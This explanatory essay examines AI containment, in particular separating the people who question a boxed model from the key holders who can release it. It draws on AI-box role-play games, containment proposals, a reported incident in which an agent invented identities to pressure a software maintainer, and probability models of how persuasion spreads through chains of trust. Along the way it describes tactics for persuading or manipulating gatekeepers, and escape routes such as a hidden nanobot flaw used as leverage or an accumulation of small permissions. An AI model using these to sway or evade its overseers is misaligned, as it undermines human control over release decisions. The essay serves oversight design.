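# Separating the people who talk with an AI from the people who can release it

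## The three roles and the risk they are meant to reduce

AI developers often restrict a new AI model until they know how it behaves. They may run it on computers with no outside connection, limit the tools it can use, or keep it from the public while staff test it. People decide when to lift those restrictions, so a model that can persuade them could escape the restrictions without hacking. One proposed answer is to let only people who never talk with the model release it.

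Suppose a laboratory runs a new chemistry model on machines cut off from the internet. The chemists who use it want it connected so that it can search papers and suppliers' databases. For two weeks, two staff members question the model, set it problems, look for signs of deception and ask what it would do with a connection. They write a thirty-page report. A colleague checks the report against the test logs, removes the long quotations from the model and cuts the text to four pages. Two managers who have never talked with the model read the shortened report. If both approve, an engineer connects the model to the internet.

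Plugging in the cable would be a release, which means lifting restrictions on an AI, whether by connecting it to outside networks, widening its permissions or deploying it to the public. The two people who question the model are evaluators, who judge it but cannot release it. The colleague who checks and edits their report is the vetter. The managers are key holders, whose approval is needed for a release and who have no contact with the AI. The four pages are the vetted summary, which is the key holders' main or only source of information about the model.

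In this example, the model argues on the eighth day that its isolation is a hazard, because without current databases it recommends reagents that suppliers have since withdrawn as unsafe. One evaluator, after forty hours with the model, comes to agree and writes in the report that isolation now creates more risk than it removes. The vetter can check numbers but not judgements, so the sentence stays. The key holders have worked with this evaluator for six years and believe the claim. On the ninth day the model correctly mentions that the logging software drops records whenever two test sessions run at once. The vetter, under instructions to remove anything the model volunteers about its own confinement, deletes this.

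So the model's argument reached the people it was supposed never to reach, and its one useful warning did not.

Something close to the first half of this has actually happened. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, which required a human maintainer's approval. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent was trying to solve its challenge, with no sign that it sought its own release, and AISI could not establish to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. Still, the agent needed a person's consent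 and tried to get it by deceiving and pressuring that person.

### Honest persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts more weight on awareness. It describes a manipulated person as not fully knowing or understanding what is going on, and a rationally persuaded person as authentically endorsing the new belief.

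The distinction is hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging and guilt trips as manipulative tactics. People notice when these are used on them, so manipulation can't be defined only as hidden influence. The same entry raises the possibility that a speaker can manipulate just by choosing which accurate facts to present. The chemistry model's case against isolation could be manipulative in this way if every statement in it were true but it left out the five best reasons for staying offline.

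Researchers disagree about which kinds of AI influence on the people in charge of AI count as a threat. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, exclude sound and unbiased argument but include lies, emotional pressure, and argument that is true but misleading. They also include honest error, such as facts that a model invents without any strategy, because it too leads to worse decisions and may be hard to tell from strategy. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, count even appeals to valid or valid-looking reasons as a form of manipulation attack when they come from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals contrary to those of its developers or users. In one of their scenarios, an AI convinces employees that it has moral standing and that its restrictions wrong it, and the employees then campaign for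 it in good faith.

The broader scope seems right for a key holder, who has to judge whether the model is safe to connect, because even an argument free of trickery may not help with that judgment. A safe model could make the argument about withdrawn reagents, but so could a dangerous one that would use the connection for other purposes. If both are equally likely to make it, hearing it gives the key holder no evidence about which model is in the machine, however good the argument is. A vetter cannot solve this problem by removing manipulative phrasing. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

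One objection to shielding a key holder from honest argument is that they will miss arguments that are correct, such as the one about the dropped log records. But the laboratory could have passed on that claim without the model's advocacy, since anyone can test it by running two sessions at once and looking for the gap. Shielding a key holder from persuasion is easiest to defend where somebody checks the model's factual claims and forwards the ones that prove correct.

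### Two keys, and who hears the argument

The three roles apply an old rule called separation of duties, which divides a task so that no single person can complete it alone. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce the division in advance by declaring certain roles incompatible, as the chemistry laboratory does when it bars evaluators from being key holders. An organisation can also enforce it when the task is carried out. The glossary's example is the two-person rule, under which any authorised person may begin an operation and any other authorised person may complete it.

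In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included a related idea, separation of privilege, among their principles for protecting information in computers. It holds that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. Once the mechanism is locked, different people or organisations can hold the keys, so a single accident, deception or betrayal is not enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command.

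Requiring two keys protects against a deception when only one holder is deceived, but much less when both are. Both can be deceived under a plain two-person rule because they may sit in the same room and hear the same argument, whereas separating the roles changes who hears it.

| Arrangement | Who hears the AI | Who can release it | What a persuader must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | The gatekeeper | The gatekeeper | Convince one listener |
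| Two-person rule | Possibly both people | Both, acting together | Convince two listeners, perhaps with one argument |
| Separated roles | The evaluators | The key holders | Convince an evaluator, whose account must then get past the vetter and convince the key holders |

The top row is the set-up of the AI-box game, in which one player acts as an AI and tries to talk the other into letting it out. The bottom row looks much safer, but how much safer depends on a condition that security specialists attach to separation of duties. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, describes separation of duties as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Collusion normally means a secret agreement, but persuasion can have the same effect without one. If an evaluator believes the model and a key holder believes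 the evaluator, the two will act together as effectively as conspirators, without either breaking a rule.

Separating the roles reduces the risk far more when each person judges the model's case afresh, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of convincing any given listener, so a lone gatekeeper releases it 20% of the time. If it must instead convince one evaluator, the vetter and both key holders, and each judges the case afresh with the same 20% chance of accepting it, the chance of release is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.16%. If the vetter and key holders instead mostly trust the person before them and accept 90% of the time, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 15%. The laboratory also has two evaluators. If either can carry the case into the report, and their minds change independently, the model has a 36% chance of convincing at least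 one, and the chance of release rises to about 26%, which is higher than with the lone gatekeeper.

When each person relies on the previous one's judgement instead of checking the evidence, they form a chain of trust. *On the boxing of AIs*, a forum post, proposed separating the "Observer", who talks with the AI, from the "Gatekeeper", who can release it. In a discussion of the post, a commenter pointed out that if information is still supposed to reach the Gatekeeper, the Observer is effectively a gatekeeper too. Whether separating the roles stops the AI's persuasion or only passes it through more people depends on how often those people check the evidence themselves.

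### What a designer has to choose

The basic idea leaves several choices open, the first being how much the summary may contain. *On the boxing of AIs* favours a report with little detail. At the extreme, the summary could be a form with twelve yes-or-no boxes, which allows only 4,096 different reports and has no room for an argument. But if one box asks whether the evaluators consider the model safe to connect, an evaluator whom the model has persuaded can recommend release by ticking it. A shorter summary keeps out the model's words but makes the key holders rely more on the evaluators' verdict. Adding raw test results gives the key holders something to check, but also lets through more material that the model has shaped.

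The vetter has a similar difficulty. In preliminary tests by Levy and colleagues, language models acting as judges were generally good at spotting bias in another model's case on factual questions, but only when they could read the documents behind the case. Human vetters may differ, but if they don't, a vetter who sees only the evaluators' report is close to useless, and one who reads the full transcripts is also exposed to what the AI says.

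A designer must also decide whether to hide the key holders' identities. AISI's agent studied the maintainers before it approached one, and a model that does not know who the key holders are cannot tailor its argument to them. Hiding their names from the evaluators too prevents an evaluator the model has convinced from informally lobbying them for its release. Keeping the names secret may be impossible in a laboratory of forty people, and anonymity makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for a bad decision.

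A key holder who reads that the model passed 97 of 100 tests will want to ask about the other three. Forbidding questions would leave the key holder to guess, but if questions are allowed and the evaluators take them back to the model, the model learns what worries the key holder. The laboratory could let key holders ask in writing and have the vetter answer from the logs. This keeps the model out of the exchange, but it does not work when the answer is not in the logs.

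*The AI box box*, another forum post, describes a committee whose members must all agree before even a brief statement about the conversation leaves the room. Requiring unanimity increases the number of people who must be persuaded, but each added member helps less when they all rely on the same evidence, because one misleading page can then mislead everybody. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Unanimity also lets any one member block a release that ought to go ahead.

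The last factor is the length of the wait between the summary and the decision. A delay lets the effect of a vivid argument fade and gives other people time to test its claims. Levy and colleagues distinguish acute persuasion, which works over minutes or days, from gradual persuasion, which works over weeks or months. A delay should help mainly against acute persuasion. If the evaluators keep talking with the model in the meantime, the delay prolongs their exposure. Delay also costs money, and *The AI box box* concedes that the method is slow and that competition could lead people to weaken the safeguards.

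### Two opposite failures

The three roles are meant to stop a laboratory from releasing a dangerous system, but a laboratory can also err by keeping a safe system restricted or by missing a true warning that the system gave. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the extreme case of computers buried under a dozen meters of concrete, which would be safe but useless. The page also describes "Alice", the only person allowed to talk with an AI. To get new technology out of it, she carries out steps that she does not fully understand, so the AI can act through her even though nobody has released it. Evaluators who cannot release a model therefore still need limits on what they do at its suggestion.

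A measure against persuasion can make a dangerous release more likely, so tightening the arrangement does not simply trade one failure for the other. In the chemistry laboratory, the vetter's strict rule removed the warning about the logs. If the key holders then approve the connection, they will be relying on incomplete test records.

The usual advice in security is to refuse by default. Since the July incident, AISI has required staff to actively justify internet access in its evaluations. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusal as the default, partly because people soon notice a mistaken refusal. The chemists will notice that their model is still offline and complain every week, but the key holders will not notice that the vetter deleted a paragraph, because they do not know it existed.

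## Role-played games with a boxed AI and the designs they prompted

People have been trying out the one-gatekeeper arrangement since 2002, in a game where a human plays the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, devised the game to settle a dispute. His opponents thought a dangerous AI would be harmless in sealed hardware with one channel to its programmers, because a programmer could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky replied that a mind much cleverer than a human's would make the programmer want to release it. No such mind existed, so he offered to play the AI himself.

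The two players type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper loses by knowingly and voluntarily letting the AI out, and wins by lasting until the time is up. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's account, describes letting the AI out as typing "you are out". The AI player can lie, plead, and promise or threaten anything within the story, but cannot offer or threaten anything in real life. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may be illogical, drop out of character or flatly reject every argument. Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. In the first game, in March 2002, Yudkowsky promised the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to get out. In the second, that July, he promised $20. He wrote most of the rules down only after the second game.

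Several of the rules favour the AI. The AI player dictates the result of any test, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one and declare that it works. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player announces that the week has passed and carries on. There is only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends or make the AI address an imaginary committee. These rules are sensible for testing whether words alone can persuade one determined person, but they exclude independent testing, real delay and second opinions, which are most of what a laboratory would hope to gain by separating the roles.

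Yudkowsky listed variants that would come closer. In one, the AI has to convince a whole committee or a majority of it. In another, the gatekeeper can physically free the AI but has no right to. In a third, the AI also wins if the gatekeeper accepts a Trojan horse from it, with an outsider as judge. He had no time to run these and left them to others.

### What the wins are worth

Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five games, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* covers the last three, which he played for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the next two. The gatekeeper who lost to him in that series later wrote that they had resolved not to care about the money because they were curious about his methods, and that they doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with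 a real reason to win.

In 2013 another player, Tuxedage, reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Tuxedage had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to read and consider each message, and could not reply "k" to everything or browse other sites during the game. Tuxedage also lost a game that January and two more in September, and thought that gatekeepers should win by default.

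Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers were far from a random sample, because his policy in 2002 was to play only people who advocated boxing and who said they could not imagine an AI persuading them. Even if the sample had been random, three releases would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Justin Corwin instead approached 26 people himself and set no time limit, but LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* records only that he and Yudkowsky each got out many times, though not every time. Tuxedage at first believed that Yudkowsky was the only other person who had ever won as the AI. If an enthusiast could overlook Corwin's 26 games, there is probably no way to know how many other players lost and never mentioned it.

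Yudkowsky says the transcripts should stay secret because readers would claim that the argument would never have worked on them. He has a point, since the AI player would have tried something else on them. But outsiders can't tell what happened from the result alone, and a gatekeeper who already thinks boxed AIs are dangerous has a motive to report a defeat, because it would help convince others. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies page, Yudkowsky denies that he offered someone $21 to concede a $20 bet. One person who read the log of Tuxedage's win as the AI confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. Even if every report is honest, outsiders can't work out which safeguard would have stopped the argument without seeing the transcript.

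Still, a few people who had decided in advance not to release the AI agreed to release it after some hours of text from another human. That refutes the claim that nobody could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper. Compared with a player in the game, a real gatekeeper has more to lose, but would have to hold out for months or years against something that could be much more persuasive than a hobbyist. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and actual rates of persuasion have to come from experiments with real AI systems.

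Perhaps the most useful detail in the record is that the gatekeeper who let Tuxedage out, a user called SoundLogic, later reconsidered and no longer stood by the decision. SoundLogic described it as something like a temporary phase brought on by the conversation. This fits Tuxedage's advice to other AI players, which is to prepare a script, find out what moves the particular gatekeeper, use unfamiliar arguments and press on so that the gatekeeper has no time to think. These tactics work best on someone who is in the conversation and can end the game on the spot.

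### A gatekeeper who won

In another LessWrong game, the AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes to an anonymous gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucrat. When the player suggested something, the gatekeeper would say that the law forbade testing it, or would have to check with a colleague, who then had a question. These delays made everything take about three times as long.

By then, however, the AI had access to the medical databases of the top 500 US hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and nanobots it had designed were loose in the atmosphere. Under Yudkowsky's rules, none of this counts as letting the AI out, since even a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a nanotechnology factory has not done so. A laboratory would have to count all of it. Access to the databases and video widened the AI's permissions, so granting it was a release, and the nanobots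 let the AI affect the physical world without anyone lifting a restriction.

One commenter on the game argued that the AI needed only to hide a small flaw in the nanobots. Once they were out, it could have announced that only it could stop them and demanded its freedom in exchange. In the story, the gatekeeper's engineers had checked the design. Another commenter objected that the argument assumed such a flaw would be easy to hide, when engineers have long experience of analysing blueprints and can treat needless complexity as a warning sign. The game cannot settle this because the players only imagined the inspection.

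The stalling used up the AI's time, but it delayed the requests one by one, and the gatekeeper apparently never asked what they added up to. Giving the three permissions to three separate key holders might have made this worse, because each would have seen a single request that looked modest. So a laboratory that divides its keys also needs someone who sees every permission the AI has. It also needs a key for acting on the AI's designs, as well as one for opening the box.

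### Moving the key away from the conversation

The early academic designs mostly tried to narrow what the AI could say. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They ruled out long undirected conversations with it and limited its answers, but left the design of the surrounding institutions outside their scope. The related *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that an attempt at manipulation would take much longer. It also suggests resetting the oracle after each run so that it cannot pursue certain long-term plans.

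It also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then work only if they all happened to tell the same one. But each extra oracle is another system that could escape. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), a proposal to run many superintelligent systems in separate boxes, lists this risk among its limitations. For example, if each of ten boxes had an independent 5% chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 40%.

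Roman Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, wanted people to supervise, maintain and interact with an AI only through unintelligent programs that have no option to release it. An AI can't charm or frighten such programs, though one reader objected that it might still find a way to exploit them. People also have to write and maintain the programs, and any of them who can replace a program can release the AI. The arrangement therefore separates the people who talk with the AI from those who can release it only if the people who can replace the programs never see what the AI writes.

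Yampolskiy added a rule that people should ask the AI only "safe questions", which a human could answer without its help. His example is a scientist with two equally promising cancer drugs, each of which takes three years to test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. A good answer saves up to three years, and a bad one wastes no more time than an unlucky guess would. The answer is a single bit, which leaves no room for a hidden message. A group of experts can check beforehand that the question is safe.

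This seems right for one question, but over twenty such questions a hostile AI could choose among more than a million courses for the research. A scientist who decided by tossing a coin would almost never follow the one the AI wanted. The same reader doubted that anyone could find safe questions on an important subject, and expected that a run of good answers would tempt people to loosen the rules gradually.

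Writers on internet forums came closer to separating the people who talk with the AI from those who can release it. One, replying to Tuxedage's list of tactics, proposed a second gatekeeper who reads the transcripts but has no contact with the AI or the first gatekeeper. Neither of them would know who the second gatekeeper is, or perhaps even that there is one. Both gatekeepers would have to agree to release the AI. The same writer wanted scheduled breaks, readers who each follow one line of argument and can block release until somebody has answered it, and other readers who watch the first gatekeeper for signs of irrationality. The second gatekeeper reads the AI's exact words and so is more exposed to persuasion than a key holder who reads a vetted summary, but the AI cannot watch the second gatekeeper's reactions and adjust.

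How much that helps depends on whether persuasion needs to be tailored to the person. In the discussion that followed, one participant expected that a superintelligence would hardly need tailoring, because its best techniques would work on almost any trained person. If so, hiding the reader would gain little. Another replied that the AI would have to find an approach that worked whatever the hidden people had already heard, which is considerably harder than the ordinary game. This participant added that the effort would take away from the AI's useful work and might show up as worse performance. The second view seems more plausible for AI systems about as persuasive as humans, given how heavily Tuxedage relied on knowing the gatekeeper.

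A commenter on the bureaucratic game proposed a simpler rule, under which nobody with the means to free the AI could have direct contact with it, and a small, carefully chosen group would talk with it in short bursts. Someone on a role-playing game's forum compared this to a prison. A guard who wants to help a prisoner escape still has to get past another guard at the front door, who has little interest in that prisoner, and knowing this makes the first guard less likely to try. This deterrence is a real advantage of separating the roles, but it depends on the guard knowing that he is doing wrong. An evaluator who sincerely believes that the model is safe will not be deterred, and will argue openly for its release to the people who can release it.

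The forum post that proposed a unanimous committee relies instead on the information lost when a go-between relays the AI's case to the committee. A hostile AI would have to persuade several people it cannot observe, through the go-between's brief statement and with no chance to reply. The post also limits the conversation to getting help with building a more trustworthy AI, so that the committee could reject anything else as off-topic. It further proposes impairing everyone's long-term memory with drugs so that nobody could act later on what the AI had said, but concedes that alcohol, the obvious candidate, would make people easier to manipulate.

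Turchin (2021) combined more than 50 containment measures into one scheme in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, including several to guard against persuasion by the AI. Under the scheme, no single person has the authority to let the AI out, and a group must discuss any communication with it. Each operator has a supervisor, delays give people time to reconsider, and any attempt by the AI to get out through manipulation triggers a shutdown. Turchin compares this to aviation, where pilots make several mistakes an hour but accidents happen only about once in a million flights, because the second pilot and other layers of protection catch the mistakes.

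The comparison with pilots makes the scheme look safer than it is. One pilot's slip does not usually make the other pilot more likely to make the same slip, but an argument that has convinced one operator has a good chance of convincing the next. And if the group that discusses the AI's messages also decides on release, everyone with authority hears the AI, as in a two-person rule with more people. Turchin gives the box only something like a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI, and would rather use a powerful system rarely. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, there is about a 90% chance that a thousand uses all pass safely. For persuasion, this estimate holds only if later conversations are no more dangerous than the first, which is doubtful if the AI remembers the earlier ones.

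### Messengers, advice and proof

The forum commenter who called the Observer a gatekeeper in all but name still thought a box within a box was not a bad idea. Some information has to come out, since otherwise nobody could test an AI or find out that it was friendly. And a persuaded Observer is in a weaker position than a persuaded gatekeeper. The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game can release the AI by typing a short phrase, while the Observer has to write something that convinces people who did not have the conversation. SoundLogic's change of heart suggests that this extra step could matter even if those people are gullible, because the Observer may have recovered by the time they answer. The objection is therefore a good reason to give the Observer the breaks and supervision that a gatekeeper would need, but not to let the Observer release the AI. The benefit of the separation depends largely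 on how much information the Observer's report can carry, a trade-off that formal models make precise.

The case of "Alice", who carries out an AI's instructions without fully understanding them, is harder to answer. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page says that asking an AI to invent a new technology gives it a very rich channel of influence. It compares checking a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick us. On this view, a box cannot be both safe and useful, and keeping Alice away from the key does not help.

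*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* replies in part that imperfect precautions are still worth having, because an AI without a manufacturing base lacks many ways of escaping, and people can check a random sample of its advice. They would ask only questions that they could solve themselves given enough time, and choose which answers to test after the AI had given them all. If a thousand answers chosen this way prove correct, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of its answers to such questions are wrong. This protects well against an unreliable AI but much less well against a patient one, since an AI that lied once in 10,000 answers would pass the check about nine times in ten, and a single lie about a nanobot might be enough. The check also gives no assurance about inventions that people could not have checked, which are the ones they most want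 from a superintelligence.

For less powerful systems, whose advice people can still understand with effort, a laboratory can require a separate key holder's approval before anyone acts on that advice. Alice would pass the design on, and someone who had not talked with the AI would have to approve building it. This delays the use of every piece of advice, and developers are moving in the other direction. The same If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies page observes that they now work hard to connect their AIs to the internet and to people's email, because connected systems earn more. In practice an AI may get out through many small permissions, as in the bureaucratic game, without anyone having to decide outright whether to release it.

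A third worry is that safeguards may make the people who rely on them complacent. When the hidden-reader design came up on LessWrong, one participant answered that a laboratory should prove an AI friendly first and take the precautions as well. Another agreed but feared that most people would stop thinking the proof very important once they knew about the precautions, and so wanted to keep precautions out of the debate until the proof was ready. A third participant, more scornful, compared the whole discussion to choosing a chain for a bear that nobody should have brought into the house.

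The best reply in that exchange was that people build power stations and spacecraft without formal proofs for all their software, because such proofs are close to impossible for large systems and hard to trust. If developers will proceed without a proof, better tests are worth recommending. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) similarly treat containment as a way to study an AI while keeping some protection against leaks, cyberattacks and social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy thinks long-term confinement is unlikely and hopes only to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

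That reply does not resolve the worry about complacency, and separating the roles may even add to it. A key holder who knows that two evaluators and a vetter have already looked at the model can easily feel that the hardest work is done. The participant who wanted to keep precautions out of the debate also suggested a standard that a laboratory could adopt today, which is to demand as much evidence of safety as it would with no other precautions.

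## Formal models of a report that stands between the AI and the decision

The best theoretical argument for denying the evaluator the power to release the AI comes from the study of bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that a negotiator who cannot concede is often better placed than one who can. Suppose a board of directors tells its agent to pay no more than $16,000 for a house, and the board cannot meet again for several months. Once the seller knows this, pressing the agent for more is pointless, and the seller can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

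The same logic protects people from threats. Schelling mentions bank vaults with time locks and trucks with signs warning that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. At Yale, where he taught, instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it, so a student gained nothing by threatening them. An evaluator who cannot release an AI is in the same position. If the AI threatens to reveal something embarrassing unless the evaluator connects it to the internet, the evaluator cannot comply, and an AI that understands this has no reason to make the threat.

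However, the AI has to know about this limit before it acts. Schelling points out that being out of town does not help if the messenger arrives with a threat that the sender can no longer withdraw. A laboratory should therefore tell the AI at the outset that its evaluators cannot release it. The laboratory can still hide the key holders' names, just as the sign on the truck does not show thieves who has the key.

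The argument also assumes that the other side cannot reach whoever can change the limit. In another of Schelling's examples, a house buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. The bet would then only "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation", as Schelling puts it. When a laboratory separates the roles, the key holders can change the limit, and the evaluator writes to them as part of the job.

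This is why the forum commenter could say the Observer was effectively a gatekeeper. The truck driver cannot open the lock but can phone the depot and ask someone to come and open it. The protection Schelling describes is therefore good against a demand for release but very weak against a demand for a recommendation.

Two of Schelling's other observations apply to the evaluators' instructions. Negotiators who may discuss only cheese and cars are hard to threaten with a tariff on something else, because they have no authority even to acknowledge the threat. A laboratory could similarly give evaluators a fixed list of questions that does not include release. But Schelling also describes how an opponent can argue people out of a commitment by persuading them that it does not cover the case at hand. An AI might argue that a read-only connection to one database is not really a release.

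Schelling mostly studied who gives way when both sides understand the situation. An AI may instead change what the evaluator believes, and working out how that affects the key holders' decision requires tracking beliefs.

### What a recommendation is worth

Suppose that before reading anything, the key holders think there is a 70% chance that the AI is safe. The evaluators recommend release for 90% of safe AIs. An unsafe AI sways the evaluators with probability q, in which case they always recommend release. If it does not sway them, they still recommend release 20% of the time by mistake. The chance that they recommend releasing an unsafe AI is therefore q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.8q.

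Bayes' rule gives the belief that the key holders should have after a recommendation. They divide the probability of a safe AI with a recommendation (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) by the total probability of a recommendation:

P(safe | recommended) = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8q))

| Chance q that an unsafe AI sways the evaluators | Chance that they recommend an unsafe AI | Belief that the AI is safe after "release" | Belief that the AI is safe after "do not release" |
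|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At q = 0.875, the evaluators recommend releasing 90% of safe AIs and 90% of unsafe ones. The key holders' probability that an AI is safe therefore stays at 0.70, whatever the report recommends. They would decide just as well without reading it, even if the evaluators worked for months and wrote in good faith.

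The decline starts well before that point. Key holders who want to be 90% sure that an AI is safe before releasing it can act on a recommendation only if q is below about 0.04. The table also assumes that key holders know q and allow for it. Those who believe that nobody can sway their evaluators will be 91% confident that the AI is safe after every recommendation. If q is really 0.5, 22% of the AIs they release will be unsafe, rather than the 9% they expected.

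Key holders can use an average value for q without knowing it exactly, because q enters the formula only through the chance of recommending an unsafe AI. If they think it equally likely that the AI can always sway evaluators or never can, they should treat the recommendation as if q were 0.5. Experiments that measure how often AI systems persuade people in direct conversation can narrow this guess.

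The example unrealistically assumes that only unsafe AIs try to persuade, so if q rises above 0.875, a recommendation becomes evidence that the AI is unsafe. A safe AI might also want to be released and argue for it just as well. If safe and unsafe AIs are equally persuasive, the belief after a recommendation is slightly higher (0.79 at q = 0.5) and falls to 0.70 only when q reaches 1. The general pattern is the same.

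### Why more approvers help less than they seem to

The obvious response is to add approvers. If an unsafe AI's case persuades each of three approvers with probability 0.3, and their errors are independent, it persuades all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. A fourth approver would bring this below 0.01.

But the approvers may all fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose about a fifth of each person's susceptibility is shared. With probability 0.06, something sways all three at once, perhaps a misleading page they all read or a colleague they all trust. Otherwise, the AI sways each person independently with probability 0.24. Each person's total risk is still just under 0.3, but the chance that all three fail is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.24³, or about 0.07.

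| Approvers | All fail, if errors are independent | All fail, if a fifth of the susceptibility is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.060 |

However many people are added, the right-hand column cannot fall below 0.06, and each added person may block a safe AI. If each approver independently rejects a safe AI 10% of the time, three approvers let it through 73% of the time and ten only 35%.

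Reducing the susceptibility that approvers share helps more than adding approvers. If a tenth of it is shared instead of a fifth, the probability that three approvers all fail is about 0.05, which is lower than for a hundred approvers who share a fifth. A laboratory might reduce the shared part by choosing approvers from different organisations, giving them reports from different evaluators, or having each write down a judgement before hearing the others'. People in other fields have measured how independent two checkers are in practice, and those results matter more here than the number of approvers.

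The same arithmetic applies to evaluators. When q = 0.5, one recommendation raises the key holders' belief from 0.70 to 0.78. If the AI has to sway a second evaluator separately, a second recommendation raises it to 0.84. If whatever sways one evaluator always sways the other, the second recommendation leaves it at about 0.78. The key holders see two signatures in both cases, but two evaluators who share an office and discuss the AI are probably closer to the second case.

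### How much the summary should carry

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described how people in a hierarchy draw conclusions from what they observe and then pass the conclusions up without the evidence. They called this uncertainty absorption. The person at the top receives a conclusion that sounds definite, has little means of judging whether it is right, and has to rely on whoever drew it. That gives the person closest to the evidence a good deal of influence over what the organisation does.

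In the chemistry laboratory, the evaluators might notice that in 3 of 40 sessions the AI gave a different answer when it seemed to think that nobody would read it. Unsure what to make of this, they might write that behaviour was consistent apart from a few sessions that may reflect unclear instructions. The vetter, who has to cut the report to four pages, might shorten this to "broadly consistent", which the key holders might read as "consistent". Nobody would have lied, but the key holders would not know about the three sessions or the evaluators' doubt.

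A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a limit on what a vetter can do about this. If the summary depends on the AI's safety only through the evaluators' report, the summary cannot contain more information about the AI's safety than the report did. Writing I for the information that one thing gives about another, measured in bits:

I(safety; summary) ≤ I(safety; report)

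*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) presents an economic model with the same structure. Only the first person in a chain observes the truth, and everyone after them can pass on what they received or conceal some of it, but cannot add to it.

The inequality can be applied to the earlier example, where the AI has a 70% chance of being safe and the key holders therefore begin with 0.88 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. A summary with three grades (say, "release", "release with conditions" and "do not release") can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. That is more than enough to answer their question, but far too little to expose them to the AI's eloquence, since a four-page argument in English carries something like 10,000 bits.

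They don't improve the quality of the verdict, though. If nobody can sway the evaluators, their recommendation removes on average 0.35 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty. At q = 0.5 it removes 0.08 bits, and at q = 0.875 it removes none.

A fuller summary lets the key holders check the verdict but also exposes them to the AI's case. Which effect is larger depends on two quantities that the laboratory could try to estimate. Suppose that with the fuller summary, the key holders catch half of the release recommendations that an unsafe AI wins by swaying the evaluators. Suppose also that when the evaluators correctly advise against release, the AI's case quoted in the summary persuades the key holders to overrule them with probability r. At q = 0.5, an unsafe AI gets out 60% of the time with grades alone. With the fuller summary, it gets out 35% of the time plus r times 40%, so the fuller summary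 is safer if r is below about 0.63.

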